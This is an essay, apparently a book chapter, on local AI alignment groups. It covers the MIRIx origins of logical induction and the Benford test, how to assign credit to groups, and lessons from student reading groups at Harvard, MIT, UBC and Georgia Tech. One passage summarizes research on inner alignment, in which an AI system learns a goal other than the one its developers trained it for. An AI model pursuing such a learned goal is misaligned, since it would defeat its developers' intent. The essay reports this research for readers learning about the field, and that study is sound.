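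The organizer called the discussion the most interesting of the year, and it was certainly better than the monologue it replaced. But the new question worked partly because it required no knowledge of reinforcement learning, and the attendees presumably learned nothing about the subject. A tutorial would have been duller, but it might have prepared them to discuss the paper.

In a December 2019 discussion on Less Wrong about when it is good advice to ignore existing research, one participant thought it almost never was, including in alignment. In their view, people shouldn't study every possible prerequisite before starting, but they will have questions almost immediately and should then look for what others have written. The participant thought that working everything out from scratch builds intuition but takes far too long.

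Others preferred to think first, then read, then combine the two. One had spent a winter break as a student trying to find a fast method for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that computer scientists believe has none. The attempt failed, but the textbook proofs made much more sense afterwards. Another agreed with this order but complained that people in the Less Wrong community often skip the reading when it gets hard, then take credit for things outsiders already know. *In defence of ignorant thinking* argues more modestly for "a bit of ignorant thinking" because nobody yet knows the best way to frame every topic, though a beginner's own approach will probably be no good.

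The disagreement is mostly about how long to think before reading, which depends on the problem. Thinking first makes the most sense when researchers haven't agreed on how to state a problem, few people have worked on it, and a proof or a short program can quickly expose a bad idea. Much of MIRI's agenda was like this in 2014. Reading first is better when the answer depends on experimental results, when many able people have already tried the obvious approaches, or when the group can't yet understand the question. More of alignment is like this now because more people have worked on it. An hour or two of unaided thought still seems reasonable for a local group, but six months would be hard to defend.

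### What AI assistants change

An AI assistant can now tell a group like Ana's that its result is standard, and usually where to read about it. This removes much of the disadvantage of thinking first, because members no longer have to read a whole textbook to find out that their result is already in it, and it also helps them catch up faster. No organizer of a local alignment group seems to have published evidence on how much difference this makes.

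The nearest evidence comes from ARENA, a selective five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. For the week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, the average estimate fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over three successive cohorts, the last in mid-2026. Better AI assistants could explain this, but ARENA doesn't attribute the fall to them. The latest cohort was also the most academically senior, and the estimates are guesses by people who had just finished the course with teachers available. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, which a regular local meeting can also provide.

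There is also some evidence that AI assistants can hinder learning. Brown University (2026) reported early findings from a course in which students built software with AI agents. A majority of the students worried that they didn't understand their own code, and most thought that using agents in introductory courses would harm learning. A research group faces a similar risk if it asks an assistant for the proof at 2:25 and never finds out why Ana's first claim was wrong. The group would probably do better to keep assistants out of the 45-minute sessions and consult them when everyone comes back together.

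## Tracing an idea back to a local group: logical induction

The real Los Angeles group that preceded MIRIx worked on an unsolved problem, whereas Ana's invented group rediscovered a textbook result. Scott Garrabrant, one of the Los Angeles group's founders, solved a large part of the problem at MIRI two years later, and he and four co-authors called the solution logical induction. He also published a dated account of how it came about, so we can ask how much of the credit belongs to the local group.

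### Giving probabilities to mathematics

Someone may not know what a computer will print because they don't know its input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know both the input and the program but not have worked out the answer, for example because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking harder can reveal the digit but not the coin toss. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that not knowing the digit is an example of logical uncertainty. An AI system with limited time has the same problem whenever it must guess the result of a long calculation.

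Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, a true mathematical statement follows from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who followed the rules perfectly would therefore be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Researchers wanted a replacement with two properties that are hard to combine. Given unlimited time to think, its probabilities should become consistent. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In the meantime, it should make sensible guesses, such as a 10 percent chance that a very late digit of π is a 7.

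Abram Demski, the group's other founder, had published a method in 2012 for assigning probabilities that became consistent in the long run, but its guesses were poor. Participants in a December 2013 MIRI workshop considered a huge range of numbers, 90 percent of which had some property. Demski's method gave a probability of about 50 percent that an arbitrary number in that range had the property.

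### A smart person at the meetup

Garrabrant had begun thinking about such problems by June 2013 or somewhat later, according to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. That December, he described a proposal to Demski, whom he took to be "just a smart person at my local Less Wrong meet up". Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing, and replied that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant later wrote that Demski was right and had the better version.

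The two tried to prove that Garrabrant's proposal worked, and in April 2014 they started the Los Angeles group partly to think about it. They eventually decided the proposal was bad, but still presented it to Soares, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein when they visited MIRI in August. At some point the conversation turned to the probability that a late digit of π is 0.

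Soon after the visit, Garrabrant proposed a new project for the group, which he called the Benford test.

### The Benford test

The test is named after Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. For a digit d, the share is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 percent for 1 and 5 percent for 9. Powers of 3 follow this law. Six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1.

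Some powers of 3 are far too large for anyone to calculate their first digit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Its first digit is a fixed fact, but a reasoner without time to calculate it can hardly do better than assign a 30 percent probability to its being a 1.

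A program passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" approaches

log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.301

as n grows, while it keeps to a time limit too short for calculating the digits. Nobody has proved that this particular sequence follows Benford's law, but any sequence that does and grows fast enough would serve as well.

A program can easily pass this test by always answering 0.301, so the paper also defines a general version. In that version, the program must find the right frequency for every sequence of statements whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a weighted coin. An earlier forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used a different sequence for the test, with an exception built in. When n is a power of 10, the nth number in the sequence is also a power of 10, so its first digit is certainly 1. A good program has to answer nearly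 1 in those cases and about 0.301 in the others.

The group worked on the problem for about six months and repeatedly failed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, though he described it as "really hacky and ugly". Writing it up was going to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for the summer job that became a contract.

The algorithm in the finished paper works roughly as follows. It finds a simple class of statements that includes the one in question and checks what fraction of them have turned out true so far. It then searches for a subclass with a clearly different frequency. If it can't find one, it uses the frequency of the whole class as the probability. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful in practice, and it wasn't designed to make the probabilities consistent in the long run.

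### Betting against the prices

At MIRI, Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm might never settle on a probability even for a single statement. His method guessed well and Demski's became consistent, so he spent about ten months trying to get both properties at once. Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method met an intermediate goal that Garrabrant had set at MIRI's summer fellowship, and a lemma by Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, helped solve a stronger version of the Benford test.

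In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realized that a reasoner lacking either property could lose money in the same way. If a share in a statement pays $1 when the statement is true and nothing when it is false, the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share.

Now take a reasoner that always prices the Benford statements at $0.50. A trader sells it one share in each of 1,000 statements and receives $500. About 301 of the statements are true, so the trader pays out about $301 and keeps $199. The average gain per share is

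0.500 − 0.301 = 0.199.

If the price were $0.20, a trader could instead buy and gain about $0.10 per share. The only price that gives neither buyers nor sellers a lasting advantage is about $0.301.

A reasoner with inconsistent beliefs also loses money. If it gives 60 percent to a statement and 60 percent to its negation, a trader can sell it one share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one share will pay out $1, so the trader gains $0.20 whichever statement is true.

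The logical induction criterion rules out both failures by requiring that no efficiently computable trader with bounded losses can make unbounded gains from the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its losses are bounded if they can never exceed some fixed sum, even when every statement still unsettled turns out against it.

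The bound on losses matters in the Benford example. Because proofs may arrive slowly, a trader that has sold 1,000 unsettled shares at $0.50 could still lose $500, and its possible loss grows without limit if it keeps selling. A more careful trader could start with $100, risk a tenth of its money on each statement, and wait for a proof or disproof before betting again. It can't lose more than $100. If 30.1 percent of the statements it bets on are true, its money grows by about 3.5 percent per bet, and after 100 bets it would typically have about $3,300. A reasoner that keeps offering $0.50 therefore fails the criterion.

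The remaining difficulty was that prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. A trader that buys it below $0.50 and sells it at or above $0.50 will trade at every price. Taylor was the first to point out that continuity solves this. If a small change in price can cause only a small change in a trader's orders, then a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

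That same day, Garrabrant and Taylor showed that a market could be safe from all such traders, and that any such market would both pass the Benford test and become consistent in the long run. The published algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one each day, then finds prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell.

MIRI's researchers spent the next six months cleaning up the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten other properties people had wanted followed from that. But the algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees only describe what happens eventually, with poor limits on how long that takes. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

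### Which steps could have been skipped

One way to divide the credit is to ask, for each step, what would probably have happened without it. The answers in the last column are guesses based on Garrabrant's account.

| Date | Step | Main credit | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Garrabrant and Demski find they share a problem | Meetup | A delay, perhaps a long one |
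| April to August 2014 | They test the first proposal and drop it | Local group | Little, if they had kept talking |
| August 2014 | They discuss late digits of π at MIRI | Center | Perhaps no Benford test |
| Late 2014 | The Benford test becomes a project | Garrabrant and local group | Half of the later problem is missing |
| March 2015 | An algorithm passes the test | Garrabrant | No MIRI contract that spring |
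| 2015 | Paid work on combining the two properties | Center | Slower progress |
| February 2016 | The betting criterion | Garrabrant, employed by the center | No logical induction that year |
| February 2016 | Continuity | Taylor, at the center | A delay |

The meetup would have been hard to replace because Garrabrant happened to meet Demski there, who was working on the same problem. Garrabrant might eventually have found Demski's 2012 paper on his own, but reading it would not have let him argue with Demski every few weeks. MIRI neither organized nor paid for the meetup, so it isn't an achievement of the MIRIx program.

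It is easier to imagine logical induction being developed without the monthly group, because Garrabrant and Demski were already working together and could have continued informally. The group did give them other collaborators and a place to bring the Benford test. Its six months of failures may have shown Garrabrant which approaches to avoid, though he doesn't mention this in his history. But the test itself was important, because the February 2016 idea was that two goals were special cases of a third, and one of those two had been the Los Angeles group's project.

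Without MIRI, Garrabrant might still have had the idea, but he would have had less time to look for it and would not have worked in the same office as Taylor. MIRI's researchers also knew about the guessing problem before the Los Angeles group existed, so they might have come up with something like the Benford test themselves.

Some of the credit belongs to people outside these groups. By the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used bets to argue for the ordinary rules of probability. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker version for reasoners who can't see every consequence of their beliefs. When a reader of Garrabrant's history asked how important these betting arguments had been in leading to the idea of a market, someone predicted in reply that they were "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important".

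### What the author lists add

The author lists are a useful check because they don't depend on Garrabrant's memory. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2015 announcement of the Benford paper, lists six authors: Garrabrant, Demski, Siddharth Bhaskar, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. The 2016 conference version adds Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of MIRI and Berkeley. Four of the seven are affiliated with universities in Los Angeles, and two have no affiliation. This fits a project that began in a local group open to anyone.

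*Logical Induction* has five authors, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor, Soares and Andrew Critch, who were all at MIRI. Only Garrabrant was one of the original six. Demski isn't an author, although the paper uses a framework he published in 2012. So the lists support the main outline of Garrabrant's account, in which the work moved from Los Angeles to MIRI and most of the local group stayed behind.

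On their own, though, the lists would be misleading. The Benford paper gives Garrabrant a MIRI affiliation, but he found the first algorithm before he worked there, and the paper doesn't mention MIRIx. Someone who divided the credit by affiliation would give MIRI part of the Benford paper and all of *Logical Induction*, and wouldn't learn that the local group existed.

### Credit that adds up to too much

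Removing one step at a time also tends to assign too much credit in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of getting logical induction by 2016 was zero with neither the local group nor MIRI, 10 percent with only the group, 30 percent with only MIRI, and 80 percent with both. Removing the group lowers the chance from 80 to 30 percent, so the group gets 50 points of credit. Removing MIRI lowers it to 10 percent, so MIRI gets 70. Their credit adds up to 120 points, but together they raised the chance by only 80.

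The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each one adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Local group: (10 + 50) / 2 = 30
- MIRI: (30 + 70) / 2 = 50

These do add up to 80. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A funder considering a local group, who knows that MIRI will exist anyway, should use 50 points, because that is what the money would buy. Someone adding up the achievements of several programs should use 30 and 50 to avoid counting part of the same theorem twice. Both uses require estimates of the four chances, which for logical induction could only be guesses.

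Based on the table, I would rank the meetup and the job at MIRI as more important than the monthly meetings between them, but I wouldn't put numbers on the difference.

### A contact in Oxford

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has been as prominent in alignment research as logical induction. It also seems to have a link to MIRIx through Vladimir Mikulik, the Oxford contact on MIRI's list, but that link alone doesn't show that the Oxford group helped produce the paper.

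The paper is about AI systems that learn a different goal from the one their developers trained them for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach the doors in a maze, where every door happens to be red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things. Nobody can tell which from its behavior in training, but a system that looks for red things would go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They named the problem of making the learned goal match the trained one "inner alignment".

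Evan Hubinger described the paper's origin in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. While an intern at MIRI, he attended its summer fellowship and heard people discuss the problem, which they called "optimization daemons". He and some other participants, including Mikulik, decided to look into it, and this led to the paper. MIRI lists Hubinger as a participant in a July 2018 workshop for interns, which fits this account. The paper acknowledges MIRI's support for the research.

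The evidence points to the center rather than the Oxford group. The group may have prepared Mikulik for the fellowship or encouraged an application, but Hubinger doesn't mention it, and Mikulik may have become the group's contact only after the fellowship. Notes from an Oxford meeting on the subject before the summer of 2018, or an account by Mikulik that credited the group, would weaken this conclusion.

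Hubinger's story does include a different local group. As a student, he ran the club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, at Harvey Mudd College in California. Running the club led him to learn about various causes and to attend a conference, where people from MIRI invited him to apply his programming skills at MIRI. A search for the paper's origins in a list of alignment groups would have missed this club.

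### Groups nobody writes about

Garrabrant wrote his history because several people had asked him how logical induction was developed. People rarely ask for such a history when a group produces nothing. Even his account relies on memory in places. He wasn't sure when he had each part of the first proposal, and he corrected the date of the main discovery after a reader pointed out that it was probably February 2016.

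The Waterloo group is a useful comparison because it was working on the same problem. Demski's 2012 paper was on the reading list for its February 2015 meeting, a month before Garrabrant found his first algorithm. In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) planned to continue with the same papers and compare which methods had which of the eight desirable properties in a list MIRI had just published. The plan was sensible and not very different from the work in Los Angeles, but it led to no known result.

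Tracing a famous idea back to its origins finds groups that contributed to it, like the one in Los Angeles, but misses groups like the one in Waterloo. This method can show that a local group contributed to one important result, but not how many groups it takes to get one. Estimating that would require records from groups that produced no important results, and these are scarce. The Waterloo group's records survive because Eisenstat sent them to a mailing list.

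## Running a reading group or student group

The Waterloo group left a few emails. Student groups have left much fuller records, because their organizers write long accounts of what went wrong for whoever tries it next. Many of these groups started as reading groups, which are now the most common kind of local alignment meeting. A reading group needs only a paper, a room and somebody willing to choose the paper, while a research workshop needs people with ideas to work on.

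### From a weekly paper to a course

The early groups mostly chose a new paper each week. In the University of Cambridge's Engineering Safe AI seminar group, someone briefly presented a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind or a university, and the others asked questions. People with no group nearby could join the AI Safety Reading Group, which met on Skype on Wednesdays. Its guests included Garrabrant and Demski, the founders of the Los Angeles group, so beginners anywhere could ask them questions.

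The Skype group has lasted unusually long. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* announces a discussion of a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At one meeting a week, 327 sessions would take more than six years. The host summarizes the text for about half an hour, everyone discusses it, and the group picks the next one.

This format suits people who already know the field. At a later discussion group in Cambridge, newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and didn't come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of the city's effective altruism group discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there, who offered to put together a structured curriculum. They tried it in early 2021 on ten leaders of local groups around the world, who could lead later rounds. Ngo taught half and Evan Hubinger taught the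 other half.

The course became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The organizers expected about 50 applications for the second round, during the pandemic, and received more than 250. Ngo, announcing a later version in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, put the most recent cohort at around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, who lead the discussions.

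In August 2022 the Cambridge organizers turned the course into a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, which moved to London in 2023 and to San Francisco in 2026, according to its *Who we are* page. Its *About us* page now lists more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. A course meant to prepare newcomers for one local reading group thus became a centralized program that anyone can take online without joining a group. Many student groups also taught the curriculum themselves.

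### Fifteen readers at Harvard and MIT

Harvard students founded their AI safety group in spring 2022, according to Nyandoro's student newspaper article, *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*. Early that fall, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT were meeting weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later they had two organizations, as *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes. More than 230 people had applied for an introductory course adapted from Ngo's, about 130 had enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending.

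More than a dozen organizers each put over ten hours a week into this, and several worked on it almost full-time. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject they were teaching, and most were doctoral students. Harvard's group also had its own office. The MIT groups started later, met in whatever classrooms they could find, and lost more people. Few universities have that many alignment researchers nearby, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a new group elsewhere can expect.

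The Harvard group's organizers thought they had focused too much on beginners. The introductory course took up time they had meant to spend on more advanced programs, and their research program, which paired 20 students with mentors, started too late for most of the students to do much research that term. The group has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and reported around 95 members in 2025.

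### Recruiting

Organizers largely agree on reaching students through their courses, majors and departments. At Harvard and MIT, organizers wrote different messages for different audiences and asked friends in advanced mathematics and computer science courses to pass them on. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv's account of 2024–25 at Georgia Tech, reports that mailing lists for particular degrees and majors gave the best return. At the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, department newsletters worked better than anything else.

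Demand often surprises organizers. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh write that they founded the UBC group hoping to get one to three students really excited in its first year. More than 50 people came to the launch event, and 58 applied for the first introductory course, of whom the group accepted 32.

Deciding what to tell these students is harder. The Harvard and MIT organizers presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that also matters. UBC's founders worried most about extinction but welcomed people concerned about bias, misinformation or deepfakes, and were then outnumbered by members who wanted to discuss present-day harms. They advise new groups to decide which risks to focus on before they grow. As part of a survey of 13 university groups published in 2024, about 15 organizers voted on questions like this at a workshop.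 Nine agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risks, and almost none disagreed.

The organizers in that survey also favored accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory course, by nine votes to two. But Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, which accepted 39 percent of the applicants to its technical course in fall 2025, later concluded that it had missed several great ones because it had too few places. It now recommends running more discussion groups if there are promising applicants to fill them, since selection is so noisy.

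### An evening a week

Student groups usually call the introductory course a "fellowship", though it pays nothing and takes an evening a week for six to eight weeks.

Most seminars expect people to read beforehand, and many students don't. The Harvard and MIT organizers moved the reading into the meetings, which meant going from seven 90-minute sessions to ten two-hour ones. They thought students understood the texts much better and had better discussions because the reading was fresh. UBC's groups read silently for about an hour and then talked for an hour, with dinner provided. MIT AI Alignment's spring syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), still assigns no work outside meetings. In the 2024 survey, nine organizers agreed that groups should read in session and two disagreed.

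That is a clear majority, but only a small number of people voted, and they were judging what seems to work. Nobody appears to have compared what students learn under the two methods. The Harvard and MIT organizers sometimes gave different sections different readings to see which were better received, so a similar test of when to read would be easy to run. A group in Buenos Aires reported that most of its participants read the material at home, but almost none did the exercises. Georgia Tech's group assigned reading as homework in 2025–26, found that many people skipped it, and is considering moving it back into longer sessions.

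Reading in session takes half of each meeting, which is too much time on existing material by the standards of MIRI's guide. It's probably still worth it for beginners who would otherwise arrive unprepared.

Many people drop out, whatever the method. At Georgia Tech, groups in the technical course kept about 50 percent of their members to the end, and policy groups kept about 85 percent. The organizers think discussion works best with five or six people, so they suggest starting technical groups with 10 to 12 and policy groups with six to eight.

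Organizers have drawn opposite conclusions about how to keep participants from dropping out, and each may be right about their own students. At Harvard and MIT, many participants liked the sessions on recent interpretability research best, but many others had dropped out before those sessions, which came in weeks seven and eight. The organizers therefore wanted to teach technical material sooner. Georgia Tech's group plans to spend less time on technical papers and more on why AI safety matters.

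Food is the least controversial expense. UBC's dinners cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a person, so seven weekly dinners for a group of eight cost at most 728 Canadian dollars. The founders suspect the dinners were one reason people kept coming, since few other UBC clubs offer free meals.

### Picking out promising members

Georgia Tech's group advises organizers to spend most of their remaining time on a few highly motivated people. Its leaders have about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers every week. They look for people who are reliable, have done something impressive in their own field, and change their plans when the evidence changes. Then they recommend those people for projects and workshops, or ask them to help run the group. One organizer had dinner with a student named Parv and recruited him as an organizer by the following week. Parv later completed the Astra fellowship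 and became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models.

Organizers in the 2024 survey voted nine to three against prioritizing talent over motivation when choosing participants. Georgia Tech's results fit this, because almost everyone there who has completed a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field showed an early interest in AI safety. This pattern helps organizers decide whom to invite to dinner, but it also suggests that the group more often finds people already inclined toward the field than changes anyone's mind.

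### Giving them projects

Most groups struggle with research projects. People who finish an introductory course usually aren't ready for a program like MATS, and few professors work on alignment. The surveyed organizers split seven to five on whether research projects are a good next step.

Georgia Tech's group has tried several approaches:

- The organizers proposed ideas, formed teams and acted as mentors themselves. They expect two of the six projects to lead to something publishable, both much later than planned. Participants said they lacked time, and the organizers noticed that it had been too easy to say yes and then slack off.
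- They asked members to choose outside mentors, propose ideas and do short research sprints, and offered to help contact the mentors. Nobody pursued a project independently afterwards.
- They ran study groups in machine learning engineering, using ARENA's materials, with help on request. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the group, which has replaced these with workshops of two or three hours.

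UBC's group had similar trouble. Nobody completed the optional project it offered over reading break, and only two people came to a one-day event held the week before final exams. Its own ARENA course kept most of its 15 participants, perhaps because it met in person, provided dinner, and had a doctoral student there to help. But in seven weeks they got only halfway through the introductory chapter.

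These failures contrast with the 13 papers that, by Georgia Tech's count, members of its group published at top conferences over two years. This is probably because members who already had research experience or a supervisor wrote many of the papers. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who recruits undergraduates from the group for his own projects, says the group is "like a third lab". The beginners he recruits join research that someone competent is already doing, which seems more promising than asking six beginners to start their own.

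Some organizers would put projects first. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* presents a machine learning club at Berkeley as a model. The club accepts around 7 percent of applicants and gives them projects that often become published papers. An organizer familiar with the Oxford group replied that machine learning students want research projects so badly that offering them early makes it hard to tell who cares about safety. The Oxford group therefore required people to take the introductory course before starting projects.

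### The funnel at Georgia Tech

In 2024–25, Georgia Tech's group received more than 160 applications and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or between 96 and 128 places. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20 percent of participants became engaged members. Even with every group full, that is

0.20 × 128 ≈ 26,

so the course produced at most about 25 engaged members from 160 applications. They also estimate that more than 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course. They conclude that it catches nearly everyone they want, along with many people who won't stay. However, the 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the course is the normal way to join.

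The group was larger the following year. The table gives its figures for applications and approximate acceptances, with the percentages worked out from them.

| 2025–26 course | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, technical | 150 | 58 | 39% |
| Fall, policy | 94 | 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Total | 359 | 169 | 47% |

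Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the group also had more than 15 members "placed in AI safety roles", in what they call an outlier year. "Placed" means that a member got a paid fellowship or a full-time job, so a fellowship of a few months counts as much as a permanent position. It doesn't mean that the group arranged the role or that the member wouldn't have got it without the group. Matlin, who went on to MATS, was already a doctoral student with his own research when he met the organizers.

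Measuring the share of participants who find work in the field would require following everyone who started in one year for several years, including those who dropped out early. Dividing 15 by 169 gives 9 percent, but this isn't that share, because many of the 15 probably took the course in an earlier year, if they took it at all, and most of the 169 have had little time to find work.

### Expecting more in Vancouver

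UBC's founders know of about seven people, out of roughly 50 in the first year's programs, who now work in AI safety. Their written goal was for at least four people to do so within two years because of the group, and they guess that it influenced at least some of the seven. The group did well by that standard, but Josh was still disappointed. He had expected strong arguments about AI risk to be enough to change many students' career plans, because he thought students gave those plans so little thought.

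He had some data to test this. At the first and last sessions of the fall course, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5.

Even this small rise may not show that anyone changed their mind, because 22 people answered the first survey and only 16 answered the second. The first ratings add up to about 75 (22 × 3.41) and the second to about 59 (16 × 3.69). If the 16 were all among the original 22, and the six who were missing at the end had first given ratings that added up to 16, an average of about 2.7, their absence alone would explain the whole increase. Nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous, but having each person write the same code word on both surveys would have allowed their answers to be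 matched.

Josh suggests why interest didn't lead to action: jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, Vancouver has no major AI safety organization, some students need a reliable income, and people can take months or years to absorb an argument well enough to change their lives because of it. The difference in placements doesn't show that Georgia Tech's methods are better, because its group was four years older than a first-year club when it had its outlier year and had doctoral students to recruit from.

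The clearest career changes may have been the organizers' own. Lucy did the Pivotal fellowship in London during the second semester, and both founders then left for direct work on AI safety. Lucy and Josh conclude that running a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans" but can be a great decision for someone new to the field.

### Training successors

*Student groups should prioritize succession planning* points out that about a quarter of a student group's potential members leave every year. Most groups also go dormant each summer, and few students have managed anything before. A group can therefore collapse within a year of doing well. The founders of UBC's group started it in their final year and struggled to find successors in time. Only one person from the first term's course wanted to lead discussions in the second term.

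Each semester, Georgia Tech's group invites promising participants to become organizers and gives them a two-week trial on real tasks, which shows how quickly they respond and whether they work well with others. New organizers then have regular short meetings with an experienced one. Yixiong and Parv also recommend writing a guide to each recurring task and keeping a directory of contacts, because a group will likely have more impact after its leaders graduate than while they are there.

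*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that planning for succession is worthwhile even for organizers who expect AI to transform the world before today's first-year students graduate. Its reasons are that these organizers may be wrong about the timing, that capable students keep arriving, and that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

### Central money, local rooms

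Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used to pay student organizers directly. Kairos ran a separate mentoring program that, by its own count, had supported organizers at more than 35 universities. In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos would handle both the funding and the mentoring. Kairos said it would fund groups at similar levels and apply a similar standard. Groups that aren't legal entities now spend the money with a capped card from BERI, a nonprofit that handles their finances, so organizers no longer receive grants in their own bank accounts.

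That fall, Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. By 2026 it supported more than 100 organizers a semester. Applications for the latest round, fall 2026, closed on July 28. Pathfinder told applicants to expect the application to take about an hour, including recorded answers to two questions. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programs for two years, and it plans to pay regional organizers who each support several groups.

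Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Until now, most groups have started when an unusual student decided to found one. The initiative looks for students who could start a group but haven't considered it, and it may lend them experienced organizers to share the early work.

Kairos describes its support for these groups as "decentralized community building". That is accurate for how the groups are run, since students still choose the members, readings and projects. Funding was already concentrated when it came from Open Philanthropy, but now funding and advice come through the same organization. An organizer may find it harder to ignore advice from people who will decide on next year's budget.

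AI Safety Collab, the shared course run by ENAIS, centralizes the teaching as well. In summer 2025, local organizers still copied the application form and made their own posters from templates. For the round that began in January 2026, ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* says the network will handle applications, scheduling and online infrastructure. Local organizers need two to ten hours a week before the course, mostly for publicity and finding unpaid facilitators, and no more than three a week after it starts. The course now lasts four weeks plus an orientation week, down from eight weeks.

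About half the participants finish, much as in student groups. ENAIS reports a completion rate of 54 percent for recent cohorts. AIS Collab Germany, a national branch, had 118 applicants in winter 2023, of whom 63 came at least once and 30 completed the course. It estimates nine to ten hours of organizing per successful participant. Its participant surveys are a rare attempt to measure counterfactual effect, but the samples are small. About half of the 18 winter respondents, and about two of the eight the next summer, wouldn't otherwise have engaged with AI safety.

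### Pressure, shallow answers and free tea

Some of the most personal criticism comes from effective altruism groups, which many AI safety groups grew out of. In *University EA groups need fixing*, a former group president recalls a retreat that went well socially but felt like a failure because none of the participants had started taking effective altruism seriously. The president had aimed to persuade people despite knowing that this wasn't necessarily the goal.

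AI safety groups can have the same problem, especially when they judge themselves by how many members change careers. *Are we cooked?*, a participant's friendly account of a 2026 workshop run by the Harvard and MIT groups, explains that such events focus people's interest by surrounding them with others who think alike, and a critic could describe them in almost the same words. The UBC survey is somewhat reassuring, because after seven weeks with the group, students mostly seem to have kept the plans they came with.

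*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News, described wealthy donors recruiting "an army of elite college students". It said that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to fight rogue AI, and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. Stanford's group offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction.

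Open Philanthropy replied that the half billion was its total spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5 percent of it had gone to student-oriented work. The $80,000 was for someone organizing full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller. One organizer's typical budget was about $7,500 for food, books, software and an annual retreat. The reply answers the claim about scale, but free dinners and paid positions can still influence what students are willing to believe.

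The same report quoted Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, who said that the conversation had been "hijacked". It also quoted other AI ethicists who think the movement draws attention away from harms such as biased mortgage algorithms. Open Philanthropy replied that both kinds of harm come from AI systems not doing what their designers intended, and that few people were working on the more speculative kind. Most organizers in the 2024 survey wanted to collaborate with AI ethics clubs on their campuses, but not to merge their introductory courses.

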